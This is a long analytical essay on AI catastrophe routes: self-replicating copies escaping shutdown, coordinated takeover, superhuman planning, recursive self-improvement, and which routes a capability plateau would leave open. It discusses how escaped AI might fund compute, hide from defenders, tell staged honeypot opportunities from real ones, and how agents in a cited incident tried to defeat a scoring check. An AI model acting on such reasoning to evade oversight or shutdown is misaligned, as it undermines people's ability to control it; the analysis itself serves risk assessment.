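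A population of AI copies grows only if each copy sets up, on average, more than one successor before defenders shut it down. Suppose a copy needs 20 days to pay for and set up another. If copies survive for 30 days, each leaves 1.5 successors, and 1,000 copies become about 58,000 after ten generations. If defenders cut survival to 15 days, each leaves 0.75 successors, and the 1,000 copies shrink to about 56 over the same ten generations. An AI that copies itself very well but hides poorly could therefore die out.

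Money would be a smaller obstacle for human-level AI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025 and used about a million H100 equivalents on average, so each cost roughly $15,000 for the year. If each chip ran 15 AI workers, a million workers would need about 69,000 chips, at a cost of $1 billion a year. To cover that, each worker would need to earn only about $1,000 a year, far less than a skilled person can earn online. The difficulty would be getting paid without proving who they were. Karnofsky expects them to solve this by recruiting people to sign contracts and rent computers for them.

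A million AI workers would use less than half a percent of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, so they might stay hidden among other customers. A hundred million would use 43% of the chips, about four times as many as OpenAI had, and no group of customers could rent that many unnoticed. So the enormous populations in Karnofsky's argument would have to run on computers whose owners believed the AI was working for them.

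In Karnofsky's main scenario, AI systems behave well while companies spread them through the economy, then try to take over once they have somewhere safe from shutdown. He thinks that deliberately running very few human-level systems would in many ways be more dangerous, because a single escaped AI could then fill the world's other computers with copies of itself and face little competition. But a sudden surge in computing use would also be easier to notice in that world.

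### Living without people

Human-level AI, as defined here, does only computer work, so it would depend on people to run power stations, chip factories and mines. If it killed everyone, its computers would stop when the power failed or the parts wore out. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* replies that AI could take over human infrastructure and use it to build its own, starting with existing robots and laboratories. That argument concerns superintelligence, and it is less plausible for human-level systems, which would have to develop the necessary machines at the pace of human engineers, however many systems there were.

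The AI systems could instead keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Small groups of people have ruled large populations this way, but their subjects could strike, sabotage equipment or revolt. AI rulers would face the same danger until machines could do the physical work. Competition might lead companies to build those machines and hand over the work voluntarily.

Once machines could maintain themselves, people might die even if no AI had the goal of killing them. Critch and Krueger point out that humans need air, water, food and certain temperatures, while machines can already operate under the sea and on Mars. An industry that did not need people could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

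### Whether people could stop them

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them are worth much less than a million different people. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they found a way to produce answers that METR understands would have passed, but they spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Defenders can also test their own copy of a model to find out what confuses it. Copies plotting a takeover could test themselves for the same weaknesses, and in time they might retrain some copies to think differently. Shared weaknesses still give people an advantage, especially in the early stages.

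The computers belong to people, who can switch them off. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they shut everything down, the remaining 29% could still run nearly 70 million AI workers by the middle estimate, but only if AI controlled all of it. Karnofsky replies that people wouldn't know when to act, because AI systems could appear to be doing their jobs. The owners would also hesitate to shut down systems that hospitals, banks and armies relied on. The owners' control is therefore a strong defence while people can easily do without AI, but it weakens as dependence grows.

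Loyal AI systems could help people fight the disloyal ones. Karnofsky is right that a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't help if AI systems everywhere sided with one another against humans, but showing that they would is the hardest part of the argument. If a tenth of the systems rebelled and the rest stayed loyal, the rebels would face nine times their number, as well as human armies and the owners of the computers. Numbers favour a takeover only if most of the systems, or those in the most important positions, turn against people at about the same time.

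People might also get a warning and act on it. Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because revolutions often have warning signs too. One of his readers replied that, unlike in a civil war, almost everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover, though humanity's record of cooperation is far from perfect. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A failed rebellion would be a clearer warning, but it could kill millions if the AI systems had access to weapons or essential services.

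### The requirement

A lasting takeover by many AI systems would need roughly human-level ability in nearly all computer work, along with physical automation that doesn't yet exist. A catastrophic attempt would need less, because the systems wouldn't have to survive it. The best AI of 2026 can already coordinate well enough to attack a company. The public evidence doesn't show that AI systems share a lasting goal of acting against people, or that they could keep running for months while people hunted for them.

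| | Catastrophic attempt that people defeat | Lasting takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Coordination, concealment and expert skill in at least one means of mass harm, with a shared aim that leads the systems to use it | Human-level ability in nearly all computer work, a lasting shared aim, and the skill to hide it and resist shutdown for years |
| Copies and access | Thousands to millions, with access to weapons, essential systems or a dangerous laboratory | Probably hundreds of millions, including most of the systems people rely on, and eventually control of machines that do the physical work |
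| Resources of the people | Nobody has to intend it; developers supply the computers, and a few human helpers may be needed | Companies and governments that have spread AI through the economy and armed forces |
| Severity reached | Ten million deaths or more if the means is a pandemic or a major war; otherwise probably far fewer | Lasting loss of control; extinction becomes possible once machines can maintain themselves without people |

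## Takeover by AI that plans better than any human group

The classic takeover argument is that one AI system, or a few working together, could plan so much better than any government, army or company that people couldn't stop a takeover. *Superhuman strategic planning* is the ability to make and carry out long plans against opposition better than the best human organisations can. An AI with this ability might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to take complete control of the world.

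Vold and Harris (2021) listed the premises of this argument in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* because they found that writers rarely set it out in full. The first premises are that people could build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, and that they might be unable to control it. Another is that its goals might conflict with human values, since a system's intelligence doesn't determine what it aims for. The last is that almost any goal would give it reasons to pursue certain intermediate aims that harm people. The argument concludes that people could build an AI that threatens humanity's existence, but not that they will.

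Vold and Harris use "decisive strategic advantage" more loosely than Bostrom does, to mean ability well above the human level in the domains that matter. An AI could be that good at hacking and still be far from dominating the world. Much of the disagreement about this route is about how an AI would get from superiority in some domains to world domination.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is more specific about the AI. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that meet three conditions:

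- advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy;
- agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, which means that this model is reasonably accurate about what the system would gain from power over people, for example by acquiring more computers or preventing a shutdown.

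These conditions require less than superhuman strategic planning. A system that hacked better than anyone but understood politics no better than an ordinary official could meet all three. Carlsmith uses them to pick out systems that could be dangerous if their goals conflicted with people's, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that a system could take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that his argument also doesn't imply that every capable AI will seek power. If the AI has only the first property and people supply the planning and awareness, the danger is that those people will seize power.

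Sceptics doubt that any system will be good enough at everything a takeover needs, including science, strategy, hacking and persuasion. The stronger reason for doubt is that some of these abilities may lag far behind others, and one serious weakness could be enough to expose the AI's plan. A weaker reason is that no human is close to the best in the world at all four, because each takes years of specialisation. General-purpose models have tended to improve at many tasks together, and copies of one model could specialise and work as a team. Developers also have commercial reasons to train models to run large organisations, which takes many of the same skills.

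### A level at which resistance fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose to any AI sufficiently more intelligent than they are. They argue that this outcome is predictable even though nobody can predict how the AI would win, just as a beginner can expect to lose to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

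In chess, though, both sides start with the same pieces. Even a perfect player would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and pawns. People start with nearly all the factories, weapons and computers, and they can cut off an AI's electricity. An AI's plan against them would also depend on facts that nobody can work out by thinking alone, such as whether a particular official will report a suspicious request. A large enough advantage in ability could probably make up for a poor start, but nobody knows how large. The advantage needed depends on how much access people have already given the AI.

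Yudkowsky and Soares separately claim that AI might reach such a level suddenly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the book's online supplement, compares AI to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more but grows exponentially if each leads to slightly more than one. Human brains are similar in structure to chimpanzee brains and only three or four times larger, yet humans have been to the Moon. A small improvement might likewise change AI greatly, and nobody knows how close AI is to such a change.

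The chimpanzee comparison is weaker than it looks because much of humanity's advantage comes from language and accumulated knowledge, and AI models learn from both from the start. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that these may not produce the same jump in AI, but its main argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. A lasting plateau below that level would defeat the argument, but slow progress would not. If AI had stalled because it lacked one ability, such as good long-term memory, a single discovery could end the plateau abruptly.

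### One concealed attempt

An AI trying to seize power would probably get only one attempt, so it would have to be highly reliable. It would also have to prepare in secret. A plan that took three years would stay secret about 70% of the time if people had a 1% chance of discovering it each month, but only 16% of the time if they had a 5% chance.

The need for secrecy also makes the plan hard to test. Armies hold exercises and criminals can try a method on a minor target first, but an AI that rehearsed a takeover in the real world would risk revealing it. It could rehearse in a simulation, but the simulation would be only as good as the AI's understanding of the people who would oppose it.

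Developers can make a takeover harder by staging false opportunities to see whether an AI takes them. Suppose that one apparent opportunity in a hundred is real, and that the AI correctly tells real opportunities from staged ones 95% of the time. About five in six of the opportunities it judged to be real would be staged. To succeed, the AI would need extremely good judgement about a situation it had never been in.

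Only a lasting takeover requires such reliability. A destructive attempt, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", doesn't.

### Better than experts at persuasion

AI can surpass experts at persuasion, which is one part of strategy, without being a good strategist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

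In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
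|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were then coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it, though the improvement in their own persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

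In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Among people who answered the survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

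This is strong evidence of superhuman persuasion in short text conversations, but not of strategic ability. The researchers chose the goal and the method, and supplied strangers who had agreed to talk. A strategist has to decide whom to persuade, of what and in what order, while opponents argue back. If an AI asked a general to hand over command, the general could take several days to check the facts and consult colleagues, and the AI's fast typing would be of little help.

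Speed would help more in recruiting many minor helpers at once, or in wearing down the staff who check an AI's work. So persuasion at this level could make a takeover easier for a system that already planned well. AI could also plateau with superhuman persuasion but mediocre planning, which would leave this route closed.

### AI research as a lower threshold

An AI too limited to take over the world might still help build one that could. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could design a better one. Vold and Harris point out that this process, an *intelligence explosion*, might begin with a much more limited system, such as one that was good at improving its own design and little else.

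AI research is easier to automate than strategy in some respects. No opponent is trying to make an experiment fail, failed experiments are usually harmless, and researchers can often measure whether a change helped. AI might therefore be able to do the research long before it could plan a takeover, and that research could then produce AI capable of planning one.

Whether the process would speed up or fade depends on how much research effort helps and how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If A is the level of AI technology and R is research effort, a simple model gives

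growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures the benefit of more effort. If it is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. If effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. But if AI does the research, better AI also means more effective research effort. When R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to

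A^(λ − β)

Growth then accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes three months. If β exceeds λ by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer, and the eleventh takes four years. In the accelerating case, A becomes infinite within eight years, which is impossible, so the model must leave out whatever would eventually slow growth.

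### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend this model and estimate whether AI progress can accelerate by itself, without more people or computers. They measure A by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, and they don't assume that R rises in proportion to A. If a 1% rise in A raises R by s%, growth accelerates only when

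λ × s > β

Past growth gives an estimate of the ratio of λ to β. If A grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both tripled each year, which makes the ratio one. Progress then accelerates only if research effort grows faster than A.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to put this in terms a company could measure. Tripling A raises a model's score by about 7 points, so a 7-point gain would also have to triple research effort just to keep growth from slowing. That is about 15% more research productivity per point.

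The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself is plausible but depends on uncertain estimates. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has A growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the requirement.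 They note that the share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI research is being automated quickly. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

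If AI instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. If it instantly did 90%, research would be ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come near the end of automation. Supervising the AI also takes time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI is improving at judgement as well as routine work. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which projects are worth doing. Together, the figures are good evidence that AI speeds up research, but much weaker evidence that the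 feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

### When a stall above this threshold would last

Suppose AI became able to do all the research at a leading company and then stopped improving. Weak feedback wouldn't explain this, because when β exceeds λ, growth slows but never stops. The number of AIs doing research would also keep rising as companies built more chips. If λ and β were equal and research effort tripled every year, A would eventually triple every year too, even without help from better AI. A plateau just above this threshold would therefore last only if something other than weak feedback stopped progress.

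Gains from better algorithms might have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. AI might also be able to improve only part of the process. If training has two stages that each use half the computing, eliminating the computing for one only halves the total. Progress would then speed up briefly and stop.

Research could also depend on an input that AI can't replace and that has stopped growing, such as computing power, electricity or suitable data. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements in algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs. In the extreme case, ability would stop rising when training runs stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first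 three months of 2026. A shortage of computers would sustain the plateau only while the shortage lasted.

Governments could also forbid AI systems from doing AI research. Such a ban would have to cover every project with enough computers, because a single project that evaded it could restart progress. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on AI research by humans, because the researchers would be software the project already had.

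Even if research did accelerate, strategic planning might not improve with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broader abilities that most real work requires. Progress could be fast in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slower where feedback is delayed or ambiguous. Strategy is an extreme case because nobody can test takeover plans by trying them repeatedly. This is probably the best reason to doubt that automated research would lead to superhuman strategy. It isn't conclusive, because the research might also produce a way of learning from very few examples, which would improve strategy too.

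### Extinction and control

An AI that had gained control would not necessarily be able to kill everyone, or have any reason to. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer in Scientific American, describes a 2025 study he and two colleagues did at RAND, a US research organisation. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or by changing the climate, and set aside whether it would want to. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

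They concluded that an AI probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too widely dispersed, and the explosions would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. They considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

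The RAND researchers also found that carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but that a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. This is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. An AI would still need control of a large chemical industry and a way to hide what it was making.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

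- an objective of causing it;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people, so that it could pursue the survivors after society collapsed.

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these was missing, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

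Critics reply that an AI could take control before causing extinction, since a conqueror doesn't need to kill most of a population to control it. The Netherlands had nine million people in 1940, and its army surrendered after German bombing killed around a thousand of them in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time, if it had a reason to.

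The reply is right that taking control could require far less destruction than killing everyone. But the Dutch example makes taking control look too easy. The Netherlands faced an army that could occupy it, while an AI would need people or machines to enforce its rule. The Dutch also had allies who later drove the occupiers out. Lasting control would require two of the four items on Vermeer's list, control of physical systems and the ability to operate without people. An AI with both could also cause extinction as a side effect. So extinction requires little further ability once control is secure and machines can maintain themselves, but it remains a separate outcome because the AI might leave people alive.

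### A lead over rivals or a level of ability

Some sceptics argue that the danger comes from ability concentrated in one place, so an AI's absolute ability matters much less than its lead over everyone else. A system that could have outplanned every government of 2020 might achieve nothing if governments had equally good AI working for them. If each disloyal system faced a thousand equally capable loyal ones, making all of them ten times better wouldn't obviously help the disloyal one.

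This is a strong objection to takeover by a single system, and it makes the speed of progress important. A developer with a six-month lead has technology 1.7 times as advanced as its rival's if A triples every year, and 5.5 times as advanced if A grows thirtyfold a year. Accelerating research could therefore turn a small lead into a large one. A plateau would let rivals catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop them.

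The absolute level of capability still matters, because designing machines that can survive without people is hard even with no rival, and human bodies don't become more resistant to disease as AI improves. Equally matched systems could do enormous damage by fighting one another, or they could agree to divide power among themselves and leave people with none. A loyal AI helps with defence only if people can tell it is loyal and give it enough authority to respond in time.

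*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people, institutions and technical safeguards can control them. Nobody has a common unit for measuring both, so the gap can't be calculated. The gap could keep widening during a plateau if people gave AI more authority or let their safeguards weaken.

### The requirement

Takeover through superior planning probably requires more AI ability than any other route here. Public evidence up to late 2026 shows AI surpassing experts at parts of the task, such as short written persuasion, but not at planning for years against capable opponents. Automated AI research is much closer and could supply the missing ability.

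| | Automated AI research, the lower threshold | Takeover by superhuman planning |
|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Nearly all the research work of a leading AI company, with gains that carry over to planning | Better long-term planning against opposition than the best human organisations, with the concealment and judgement to succeed in one attempt |
| Copies and access | Probably tens of thousands, with access to a developer's code and computers | One system or a few that cooperate, with enough access to gain resources; eventually control of machines that maintain themselves |
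| Resources of the people | A company or state with very large amounts of computing and electricity | Nobody has to intend it; a developer whose AI is far ahead of any that could help people resist |
| Severity reached | None by itself | Lasting loss of control; extinction becomes possible once the AI no longer needs people |

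## Which routes a plateau at each height would close

If AI stopped improving, the routes that stayed open would depend on how capable it had become by then. Four heights cover most of the range:

- the best AI of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4;
- the best AI of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra;
- human-level AI, which can do nearly all computer work about as well as a skilled professional;
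- AI somewhat better than the best human teams at research, engineering and hacking, but no better than the best human organisations at long-term planning against opposition.

AI has already passed the lowest height, but that height still matters because anyone with a good home computer may now be able to run AI of about that ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year.

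In the table below, a route is *open* if AI at that height has the ability the route needs, though the catastrophe may still be unlikely. It is *narrowed* if AI could contribute only where people or circumstances made up for much of what it lacked, and *closed* if AI would fall well short even then. It is *disputed* if the evidence supports more than one of these ratings. The entries are judgements based on the requirements in the earlier sections, and they describe the moment when progress stops.

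| Route to catastrophe | Best AI of mid-2025 | Best AI of autumn 2026 | Human-level AI | Better than the best teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known pathogen, partly trained group | Narrowed | Disputed | Open | Open |
| Novel pathogen, professional team | Closed | Disputed | Open | Open |
| Cyberattack that kills ten million | Closed | Narrowed | Disputed | Disputed |
| War through mistaken or hurried escalation | Open | Open | Disputed | Disputed |
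| War through a threat to retaliatory forces | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Disputed |
| War through an attack on a rival's AI project | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Open |
| Gradual disempowerment | Closed | Closed | Disputed | Open |
| Lasting, worldwide seizure of power by a small group | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Disputed |
| Catastrophic takeover attempt that people defeat | Closed | Narrowed | Open | Open |
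| Lasting takeover by many AI systems | Closed | Closed | Disputed | Open |
| Takeover through superhuman planning | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

No plateau height would close every route. A plateau at the mid-2025 height would close seven of the eleven, but one at the autumn 2026 height would close only four, so a little over a year of progress made a plateau much less protective. All four heights close takeover through superhuman planning because they exclude such planning by definition. But at the upper two heights, AI could do AI research, which might end the plateau.

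An attack on a rival's AI project is the only route that depends more on what governments believe about AI than on what AI can do. If AI plateaus at either of the lower two heights, the motive to attack fades as governments come to accept that AI has stalled. At the upper two heights, the motive remains, because a country with more chips could run many more AI engineers and military planners than its rivals, and so might still gain decisive superiority.

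### The disputed entries

Whether a plateau at the level of autumn 2026's AI would close the known-pathogen route depends on how close partly trained groups were to succeeding without help, which we don't know. The best models probably know enough to advise such a group, but nobody has published a laboratory trial that tests this. Because the possible harm is so large, it seems safer to assume the route would stay open.

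Whether a plateau would close the novel-pathogen route depends on how much of the work specialised design tools can do. With good tools, a professional team might need no more from general AI than today's systems can do. The team would still have to supply the laboratory and years of experiments, so the route is probably better described as "narrowed" than "open".

Human-level AI could learn how a particular power plant works and run thousands of intrusions at once, which today's models have not been shown to do. The plant's operators would have the same AI, so whether the cyberattack route is open at the upper two heights depends mostly on how fast operators can repair their systems and whether they can run them by hand.

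War through mistaken escalation might become less likely at the upper heights because better AI would misread fewer signals. It might instead become more likely because officials would trust the AI more, as in the earlier example of a warning system. A government that kept independent checks could benefit from better AI, but if it dropped them, it might be worse off than with a system nobody trusted.

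Neither gradual disempowerment nor a lasting takeover could happen until machines can do the physical work, and human-level AI doesn't by itself provide those machines. But even if AI never got better than that, millions of AI engineers could spend decades improving robots. For anyone who expects them to succeed, both entries amount to "open, after a delay". I expect the delay would be long enough for people to notice, but nobody knows whether they would act.

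Two disputes remain at the highest plateau. AI that outperforms the best engineering teams could design better sensors and missiles, but a state would still have to build them, probably in view of its rivals, before it could disarm anyone. The AI could also design reliable armed machines for a small group that wanted power. Rivals abroad would soon have equally good AI, which would make it harder for one regime to dominate the world but wouldn't stop a separate regime in each country from entrenching itself. If that happened nearly everywhere, most of humanity would have lost control even without a world ruler.

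### What can still change

A plateau stops the growth of general ability, but people can still make AI cheaper, run more of it, build better software and tools around it, and trust it with more.

Cost falls because developers learn to get the same ability from a smaller model. In an example from RedMonk (2026), a small Llama model from July 2023 scored 15% on a test of grade-school mathematics, and a Granite model of about the same size scored 93% in May 2026. Scores on such an easy test are weak evidence about dangerous abilities, and newer models may have trained on similar problems. Still, a large fall in cost would let more people make more attempts, which matters most for cyberattacks and biological misuse.

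More copies matter most for takeover by many systems and for gradual disempowerment. If the number of chips kept growing, AI that was once too scarce to replace most office workers could later replace them. But more copies can't give the systems a shared aim, so they make a takeover possible without making it much more likely.

The software around a model can make it much more capable by giving it tools, memory and further attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks, which rose to 10.5 hours when the testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens. At the recent pace the study measured, a doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. Part of the gain comes from giving the model a second try, which an attacker can also do.

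Clark describes another example in his newsletter, Import AI. Researchers in Canada and Britain built a prototype computer virus that uses existing open-weight models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' own chips to find further victims. A research prototype is far from an attack that kills anybody. But even without a new model, it weakens one obstacle to a takeover attempt, the need for escaped AI to pay for its computers.

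Specialised tools can also keep improving. Better biological design tools would widen the route through novel pathogens, better sonar analysis the route through threats to retaliatory forces, and better robotics the route through seizures of power. These improvements are the most likely to turn a "closed" or "narrowed" entry into an open one, because they supply abilities the general model lacks.

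People can also give AI more authority. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, and that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Neither figure shows what decisions the AI makes, and the employees may only be using it to draft emails.

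A plateau might itself encourage people to give AI systems more authority. An army that expects a much better model next year has a reason to delay rebuilding its procedures around this year's, and a plateau removes that reason. People might take some authority back as they learn from long use where a system fails, but they would learn too late if a warning system's first serious failure started a war. Growing authority therefore makes mistaken escalation more likely at every plateau height, and makes it easier for AI systems, or a few people who control them, to seize power.

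### Open-weight models

Spread is the best-measured change. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In October 2025 it estimated the lag at three months.

The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Earlier that year UK AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months, which was shortest on brief tasks and longest on long simulated attacks, for which it tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. CAISI, a US government body, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public tests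 understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into about eight.

The lag is short whichever figure is right. If the leading models had stopped improving in autumn 2026 and open-weight developers had kept up their pace, they would have reached the same height by about the middle of 2027. The last stretch could take longer if it depends on methods that the leading companies keep secret, and companies could stop publishing their models. But because the leading models would no longer be improving, a slower developer would still catch up, only later.

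Companies' safeguards become much less effective at that point because they rely on keeping the model away from dangerous people, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* stresses. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are also much cheaper to run. The spread of open models therefore opens the routes through known pathogens and cyberattacks to more people, since restricted access is an important defence against both. It makes little difference to war, because the governments concerned already have good AI. It makes a seizure of power harder, because the plotters' opponents can run the same models.

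In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. While AI keeps improving, each new ability starts another buffer. A plateau would bring the last one. Once that buffer ended, attackers would have AI as good as any in existence, but they would no longer get better AI every few months.

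A buffer helps only if people use it. Lawfare compares it to a Covid lockdown, which held off the worst but needed an exit strategy. In that comparison, the vaccine would be AI that helps defenders find and repair flaws. But repair is slow, and attackers can exploit the delay. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that, in a test, GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

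### Risk over decades

A plateau could last a long time, so even a small yearly risk matters. If the chance of a catastrophe is r every year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

A risk of 0.5% a year adds up to about 22% over 50 years, 63% over 200 and more than 99% over 1,000. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks of losing control of powerful AI also accumulate over time unless they are perfectly correlated, so surviving for thousands of years takes nearly perfect safety.

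Time also helps defenders. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.5% but better defences cut it by 5% every year, to 0.475% in the second year. The total risk is then about 9% over 50 years, and it never reaches 10%, however long the plateau lasts. About half of the 50-year total falls in the first 12 years.

Which of these calculations is closer to the truth depends on the early years, when AI is still spreading and defences are still weak. If the yearly risk rises by 10% a year for ten years and then falls by 5% a year, the 50-year total is about 24%. That is slightly higher than if the yearly risk had stayed constant, even though defences improve for the last 40 years.

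Perfect correlation would have a different effect. Suppose nobody knows whether a route is open, and there is an even chance that it is closed or that it carries a risk of 1% a year. The average risk is again 0.5% in the first year, and the total over 50 years is similar, at about 20%. But the total can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the route is closed. Waiting would also reveal little about whether the route is open, since 50 years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that it is open only from 50% to 38%.

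### Whether resilience catches up

People disagree about whether defences will improve at anything like the steady 5% assumed here. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes limiting what AI can do from adapting to it, which means reducing the harm done by AI of a given ability and spread. Once AI has plateaued and spread, most of what can still be done to reduce harm is adaptation.

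The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did, and recommend *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm. In their view, the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, because harmful requests often look harmless. A request for a persuasive email is the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a good email filter can block the fraudulent one, whoever wrote it. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on suppliers' checks and order screening.

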